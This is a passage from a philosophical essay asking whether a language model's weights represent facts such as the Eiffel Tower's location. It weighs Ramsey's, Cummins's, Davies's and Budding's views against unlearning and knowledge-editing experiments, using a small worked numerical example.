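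Unlearning produces the reverse case, in which the weights seem to keep information that the model once used and no longer does. On the third concept, the weights stopped representing the information when the model stopped using it. A theory based on past selection can allow that they still represent it, just as a heart that has stopped beating still has the function of pumping blood. If the weights acquired their function when the model first learned the material, they could keep it after their effects had been blocked. But unlearning is also training, and it favours weights that don't lead to the old answers. Someone who holds a theory like Shea's would have to decide whether the second round of training removes the old function or only prevents the weights from performing it.

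## Whether weight-stored facts are only dispositions

Unlearning can remove a model's tendency to give an answer while leaving the stored information in place. Some philosophers would question whether the model ever had anything more than the tendency. On their view, training disposes a model to produce "Paris" when a prompt calls for the Eiffel Tower's location, much as a sugar lump's structure disposes it to dissolve in water. They see no more reason to think that the weights represent anything about the tower than to think that the sugar represents anything about water.

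### Ramsey's case against tacit representation

In *Tacit representation and its problems*, a chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) examines several loosely related notions that he calls tacit. They share the idea that a system can represent information through its dispositions, without containing an explicit statement of it. He rejects them all, as he rejected the receptor notion of representation. *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, a blog post outlining the book, describes tacit representation as lacking vehicles, the items that carry content. Without such items, it is hard to see what could have the job of representing.

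A system that behaves as if the tower were in Paris must have some internal structure that makes it behave that way. That doesn't mean the structure represents the tower's location, because every disposition has a physical basis, including the sugar's. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of the same book, Ramsey asks readers to imagine an explanation of a mental ability that describes a purely mechanical process and involves no representations. But many theorists would say that any structure causally responsible for the ability implicitly represents the system's know-how. By that standard, a non-representational explanation is almost inconceivable, and calling something a representation adds little to saying that it has effects.

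A defender of the dispositional view can accept nearly everything researchers have found about language models. Suppose an engineer knows how the landmark matrix W responds to every key and how every possible edit would change its responses. Adding that W represents the tower as being in Paris would not improve any of the engineer's predictions. The defender can even grant that the tower has its own component, T, because a disposition can have an identifiable basis that isn't a representation, as sugar's solubility does.

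Two features of trained models also fit the dispositional view. First, dispositions come in degrees, and training might raise the probability of "Paris" from one in a million to 0.3 and then to 0.95, whereas a sentence is normally either in a database or not. Second, a model that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris will usually answer "no" when asked whether it is in Lima or Lagos, although it can hardly store a separate item for every city where the tower is not.

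Neither feature settles whether weight-stored facts are only dispositions. T could keep the same content while its effect grew, as ink can darken without changing what a sentence means, and all the denials could depend on one stored item. Still, the denials show that some of what a model gets right has no separate item in the weights, and it is disputed whether anything does.

### Dennett's chess program

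Daniel Dennett heard the designer of a chess program complain that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful for predicting the rival's play, since opponents could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. The rival program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) describes several ways a chess program could develop a tendency to bring its queen out too early. Suppose the program considers its pieces from least to most valuable and turns to the queen only if no other piece has an acceptable move. If it also prefers aggressive moves, which are scarce in the opening, the other pieces will score badly and it will turn to the queen too soon, even though the order seems meant to hold the queen back. The tendency comes from the order of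 the steps and the scoring together.

Alternatively, the program might use poor tactics for controlling the center, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. In that case the tendency depends on the opponents as much as on the program. Cummins compares this to directions to a house that mention only turns and a parked car. They lead to the house from the right starting point, but they don't give its location. Someone with two sets of directions might have to follow both, on the ground or on a map, to find out whether they lead to the same place.

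A language model can be right about the tower for similar reasons. If a prompt mentions a walk from the Louvre along the Seine to the Eiffel Tower, the model could produce "Paris" without having stored anything about the tower. Even the bare name is a clue, since a model could guess a French city from "Eiffel". A test of whether the weights hold the fact therefore has to rule out that the prompt supplied it.

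Cummins then considers a program that does contain an instruction to deploy the queen early in the game. He holds that this machine executes the rule but does not represent it. A rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, then stretch" in much the same way, and represents it only in a degenerate sense. The chess machine does represent the positions of the pieces, because it records them and consults the record when choosing a move, but it never consults the instruction in this way. The software that runs the program reads the instruction, but that software is a different system from the chess player, and engineers could build the same player as a circuit with no written program.

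This is a harder challenge to the view that weights represent facts than the original queen example, because here the tendency has a separate basis that an engineer can find and change. T could be just as easy to find and change and still be only a rule the network executes.

Another of Cummins's examples suggests how to tell the difference. A novice at repairing appliances believes that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in, and works out from this that the plug is worth checking. An expert has the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug" and needs no such reasoning. The expert is faster, but the novice's belief has more uses, such as predicting what will happen if someone pulls out the plug. Edited facts in language models look more like the expert's rule. An edited model gives the new city when prompted with the tower, but doesn't give the tower when prompted with the city,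 whereas a stored statement could be used to answer both prompts.

Cummins still allows that such a system has representations, since it constructs them by executing rules as it runs. The same could be true of a language model. As the model processes the tower's name, the vector at that position picks up attributes that later layers can use. Perhaps the activations then represent the tower as being in Paris, and the weights only dispose the model to build that representation. Between prompts, the model would have only the capacity to represent the fact.

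### Replies in defence of stored information

Some philosophers defend explaining what a network does by pointing to particular data stored in it. They distinguish distribution, in which one item takes up many weights, from superposition, in which many items share the same weights. They consider distribution harmless, since a photograph also takes up millions of bits on a disk. Any problem would come from superposition, which makes it hard to attribute an answer to one stored item rather than another.

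A suitable account of causation can answer the objection that it is empty to explain a network's output by what the network has stored. One simple test is to ask what the network would have answered if it had stored everything except this item. Without T, the landmark matrix gives no answer for the tower, so it is informative to say that the network answered "Paris" because of what it had stored about the tower. The same explanation would be false of a network that answers "Paris" for every landmark, although the two networks agree on this prompt. But a supporter of the dispositional view could accept all of this and replace "what it had stored" with "the basis of its disposition".

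Other critics of Ramsey think superposition looks mysterious only because he treats the whole weight matrix as one vehicle. If each vehicle is instead a fan-in, the set of weights leading into one unit, then no two vehicles share a weight. But several facts can still share a vehicle. The rows of the landmark matrix are the fan-ins of a Paris unit and a Berlin unit, so the facts about all the landmarks in Paris would share the first row.

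A more combative reply uses Ramsey's standard against the maps he accepts as representations. If someone cuts a map into squares and reassembles them in the wrong order, a spy who knows how they were rearranged can still navigate with it. Both the jumbled map and the ordinary one are useful only to someone who knows how to read them, so on this argument a map fits its city only given people's practice of using maps. A map inside a system with no reader would then fail the job description challenge, as a disposition does.

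Ramsey's toy car is a good answer to this argument. A groove keeps the car on the road without anyone reading it, and if someone rearranged sections of the groove, the car would drive off the road. Even if the argument worked, it would help the case for weights only by showing that everything else is no more representational than they are.

According to Sprevak, Ramsey expects scientists to be able to carry on much as before if they speak of relays and dispositions instead of representations. Sprevak himself thinks that representations help explain why a system succeeds. A model's disposition to say "Paris" explains why it gives that answer, but explaining why a tourist who follows its advice reaches the Eiffel Tower also requires the fact that the answer matches the tower's location. The dispositional view can explain this match by adding that the training text was reliable and so left the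 model disposed to say something true. The case for representational content is stronger when one match explains many different successes, from a workable itinerary to a correct time zone, because the dispositional view has to list many dispositions that all happen to suit the same city.

### Dormant records

Something that a system isn't using can still be more than a disposition. Suppose a database contains the entry "Eiffel Tower: Paris", and nobody has looked it up for a year. The database is disposed to return "Paris", but it also contains a record, even while that record is dormant. The weights behind an answer are also dormant most of the time, and this shouldn't count against the claim that they represent a fact.

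Many dispositions have an identifiable basis that is not a record. Someone who has recovered from measles is disposed to fight off the virus, partly because of long-lived cells that respond to measles but not mumps. The immunity results from past exposure and can last for decades with no virus present. Yet Ramsey uses the immune system as an example of something that responds reliably without representing. In Dennett's version, the chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early doesn't even have a basis of its own. An engineer could remove this tendency only by changing the program's scoring or the order of its steps, and either change would affect many other moves.

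Editing experiments suggest that a landmark's location is more separable in a language model than the tendency to bring the queen out early is in a chess program, because people can change the location with limited effects on related facts. A model's readiness to deny that the landmark is in Lima is more like the chess program's tendency, since it probably depends on both the stored location and a general ability to compare places.

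Immunity to measles is separable too, so separability doesn't make T a record. Being able to write new items in the same format doesn't either, since a vaccine adds a new immunity that the rest of the immune system can use. But the immune system uses its response to measles only to deal with measles, whereas a database program can return an entry, count it, sort it or check it against another entry. T resembles a database entry to the extent that the network can use what T returns for different purposes. Results on what follows from an edited fact are mixed, which puts T somewhere between a database entry and immunity to measles.

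### Memory traces in the brain

Philosophers have a similar dispute about human memory. An experience leaves a lasting trace in the brain, which many neuroscientists locate largely in the strengths of the connections between neurons, the biological counterpart of weights. On one view, the trace carries the content of the experience, and remembering retrieves that content. On the rival view, the trace only enables the brain to reconstruct the experience when prompted, and there is no content until the person remembers.

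The rival view fits the fact that people fill gaps in their memories with plausible details, so what they recall may never have been in the trace. But something has to explain why a person recalls one particular dinner and not another, and why so many of the details are right. Supporters of contentful traces think only stored content can explain this. Their opponents answer that a trace can be specific without being about anything, just as a scar can have the shape of the blade that caused it.

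Gallistel has raised a different doubt about synapses. Some animals can wander for food and then head straight home by keeping track of how far they have gone and in which direction. Gallistel argues that explaining even simple abilities like this requires a memory that the brain can write to and later read by address, as a computer does, and that the mechanisms neuroscientists usually propose could not provide one. But at least one neural network model of this kind of navigation appears to meet the challenge, so it is too early to rule out storage in connections.

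A language model has something like a memory it can write to and read from, in its activations and the text of its prompt. After the weights have produced "Paris", the model can combine it with other information, for example to plan a train journey. This makes it easier to explain how models reason with stored facts without assuming that the weights themselves have content, which supports the view that representation begins at retrieval.

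The comparison with human memory also has limits. Remembering something can change a person's memory of it, whereas answering a question doesn't change a trained model's weights. The model's answer about a landmark therefore depends on a fixed source to a degree that a human recollection doesn't. But models also fill gaps by guessing, as people do. One correct answer is poor evidence of a specific trace, since a model might give the right birthplace for an obscure French painter simply because Paris is a good guess.

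### Davies's middle position

In 1990 Martin Davies proposed a kind of knowledge between explicit representation and mere behaviour, and Budding later applied this idea to language models. A system has explicit knowledge if it retrieves a statement, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and answers because of that statement. At the other extreme, a system may merely conform to a rule, producing the outputs the rule would give.

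Conformity to a rule is too weak to explain much. Budding imagines a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It might conform equally to the rule that animals with pointy ears are cats and the rule that animals with slitted pupils are cats. W. V. Quine had raised a similar problem for Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. If several sets of rules fit what speakers say, and the speakers can't state any of them, it is unclear what would make one set the rules that guide them.

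Davies answers by looking at the causes inside the system. His main condition, causal systematicity, requires the processing to follow the same pattern as the meanings of the inputs and outputs. All the answers about the tower's location should share one causal common factor, and all those about the Brandenburg Gate's location should share another.

Davies also requires that the inputs and outputs have meanings, as words do, and that inputs with related meanings share some physical property that sends them to the same mechanism. For example, one input unit might be active whenever a prompt mentions the tower. Davies calls this last requirement "syntactic structure", though it has nothing to do with grammar.

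Davies thought that networks with distributed representations fail this condition. In such a network, the activation pattern for "coffee" may differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", and the two patterns may have no part in common. They could then set off different processes, so nothing would ensure a causal common factor, and the network would have no tacit knowledge about coffee.

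### Telling one mechanism from three

Two networks can give the same answers to three prompts about the tower even though one uses the same stored association for all three and the other has memorised each prompt separately. Only the first has a causal common factor. An engineer can tell them apart by changing part of each network.

The landmark matrix can serve as the network with one mechanism. Suppose the surrounding words slightly alter the tower's key. In each output below, the first number is the score for Paris and the second is the score for Berlin. As before, the edit replaces T to move the tower to Berlin.

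| Prompt | Key | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in | (1, 0) | (1, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.96, 0.80) | (0.21, 1.10) |
| Tourists climb the Eiffel Tower in the city of | (0.96, −0.28) | (0.96, 0.35) | (−0.21, 0.82) |
| The Brandenburg Gate is in | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 1) | (0.6, 1) |

Before the edit, Paris has the higher score for all three tower prompts. The edit, a single change to the weights, reverses all three answers but does not change the answer for the gate.

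Suppose the memorising network has a separate unit for each tower prompt, with a threshold so high that only that exact prompt activates it. Each unit writes (1, 0), which favours Paris. If the engineer changes the outgoing weights of the unit for "The Eiffel Tower is in" to (0, 1), the model will complete that prompt with "Berlin", but it will still answer "Paris" when asked where to go to see the tower.

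The engineer also has to choose the right place to intervene. Even the memorising network has an output unit for "Paris" that all three prompts share, and disabling it would change all three answers. But this would also change the answer for the Louvre, so the unit isn't specific to the tower. Altering how the network processes the word "Eiffel" might change all three answers too, along with its answers about the tower's height and builder. A causal common factor for the tower's location should affect neither the answer about the Louvre's location nor the answer about the tower's height.

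### Budding's argument

Budding argues that language models satisfy a weaker version of Davies's conditions. It requires only that the model give inputs with similar meanings nearby vectors, which then tend to lead to the same processing, and not that the inputs share an identical part. Budding attributes the nearby vectors to the embedding layer, which places words with similar meanings close together. Budding also takes the editing results of Meng and colleagues as preliminary evidence that the processing is the same, because an edit made with one prompt usually changes the answers to paraphrases too and mostly leaves answers about other subjects unchanged.

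The three keys in the table support part of this argument. They differ but share a causal common factor, so Davies was wrong if he thought such a factor requires inputs with an identical part.

For many prompts, the weakening isn't necessary. GPT-style models process text from left to right, so the vector at "Tower" depends only on the words up to that point. At every layer, it is the same in "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of". The embedding table also gives a token the same row wherever it occurs, so "coffee" starts with the same vector in both of Davies's phrases, and the surrounding words affect it only later.

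Prompts that refer to the tower in other ways, such as by a misspelling or its Japanese name, are harder cases because they may share no tokens with the English name. Yona and colleagues found units that respond to such variants, mostly in the first six layers. This suggests that early layers do much of the grouping that Budding attributes to the embedding layer, which changes the details of the argument but not its conclusion.

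Keys can be close together without sharing the relevant property, though. The key for the prompt about seeing the tower is almost as close to the key for the Brandenburg Gate (dot product 0.80) as to the key for the prompt about climbing the tower (0.84). The tower prompts lead to the same place because T responds to the direction (1, −0.75). The tower keys have dot products of 1, 0.75 and 1.17 with that direction, and the gate's key has a dot product of 0.

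If Davies counts having a large dot product with this direction as the shared property he wanted, his condition excludes very little. The three prompts in the memorising network also share a property, since each activates one of three particular units. To exclude this, he would have to require a property that a single mechanism responds to, and his condition would then no longer be separate from causal systematicity. So Budding's case depends almost entirely on whether language models have causal common factors.

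The editing results are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Suppose an engineer adds a fourth unit to the three separate units of the memorising network, and this unit responds to every prompt about the tower by writing (0, 2). The output for each prompt is now (1, 2), so the network answers "Berlin" all three times, and its answers for other landmarks stay the same. The edit passes the tests for paraphrases and for neighbouring subjects, even though the original answers had no common factor until the engineer added one. Hase and colleagues found that edits often work at layers where there is no sign of the original fact, so something like this could happen in a real model.

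Budding recognises that Hase and colleagues' results are a reason for caution and that a causal common factor might span several layers, but the problem goes beyond finding the right layer.

A better test would disturb the original mechanism without adding a new answer. Yona and colleagues did this by reversing the activation of the Barack Obama unit. Their result is good evidence that facts about a subject share a common factor, but it covers many facts at once.

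Researchers could also record a candidate mechanism's activity on a prompt about the Brandenburg Gate and insert it while the model processes each prompt about the tower. If the mechanism is the common factor for location, the answers about the tower's location should all change to "Berlin", while answers about its height should stay the same. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use the theory of causal abstraction to give a general account of what it takes for a system to carry out a computation. Roughly, researchers propose a simple causal model, perhaps with one variable for the landmark and another for the city, and match each variable to some part of the network. They then check that changing the part has the effect the causal model predicts. This is more demanding than a single successful edit, because the match has to hold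 for many landmarks and many changes.

### Tacit knowledge without representation

Even if language models pass these tests, it won't follow that their weights represent anything, because Davies requires only the inputs and outputs to have meanings. Budding follows him and allows that a causal common factor may have no meaning of its own. But Budding thinks the internal structure of a successful language model probably reflects word meanings in some way.

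A simple machine can meet Davies's conditions without internally representing any facts. It has three buttons, labelled "Eiffel Tower", "la tour Eiffel" and "Eiffelturm", all wired to one relay that lights up a sign reading "Paris". Another set of buttons and another relay do the same for the Brandenburg Gate and "Berlin". People have given the labels and signs their meanings. Every button for the tower closes the same circuit, and rewiring its relay changes all three answers without affecting the gate. The machine therefore meets Davies's conditions, and the relay is clearly a causal mediator, but it does not represent the tower's location.

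Someone might conclude from this that Davies's conditions are too weak for knowledge of any kind. Budding leaves open whether "knowledge" is the right word, and is mainly interested in what the causal structure can explain. The conditions help with that because they distinguish a network with one mechanism from one that has memorised its answers. But they don't refute Ramsey's view, since he could accept that a model has tacit knowledge in this sense and still deny that it has tacit representations.

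Calling knowledge tacit doesn't rule out representation either. Budding distinguishes two reasons knowledge can be tacit: observers may need special tools to find and interpret it, or its internal basis may be impossible to describe in meaningful terms, even in principle. If researchers found a component like T in a large model and could describe it as storing the tower's location, the knowledge would be tacit only in the first sense. Whether the description was correct, and not just convenient, would still depend on how the network used the component.

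Tacit knowledge may also fall short of belief. Believing that Paris is the capital of France plausibly requires some idea of what a capital is, and Budding notes that people can use beliefs for more purposes than they can usually use tacit knowledge. For Cummins, a believer must be able to reason from its beliefs and assess them against evidence. A model may do some of this within a conversation, but its weights don't change when a user presents good evidence that the tower has moved.

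Some philosophers think that belief is just a broad pattern of dispositions, which may include dispositions to have certain experiences. On their view, a model with the right pattern could believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris without representing that fact anywhere. A model that represented the tower's location but used it only to complete one kind of sentence would not have the belief.
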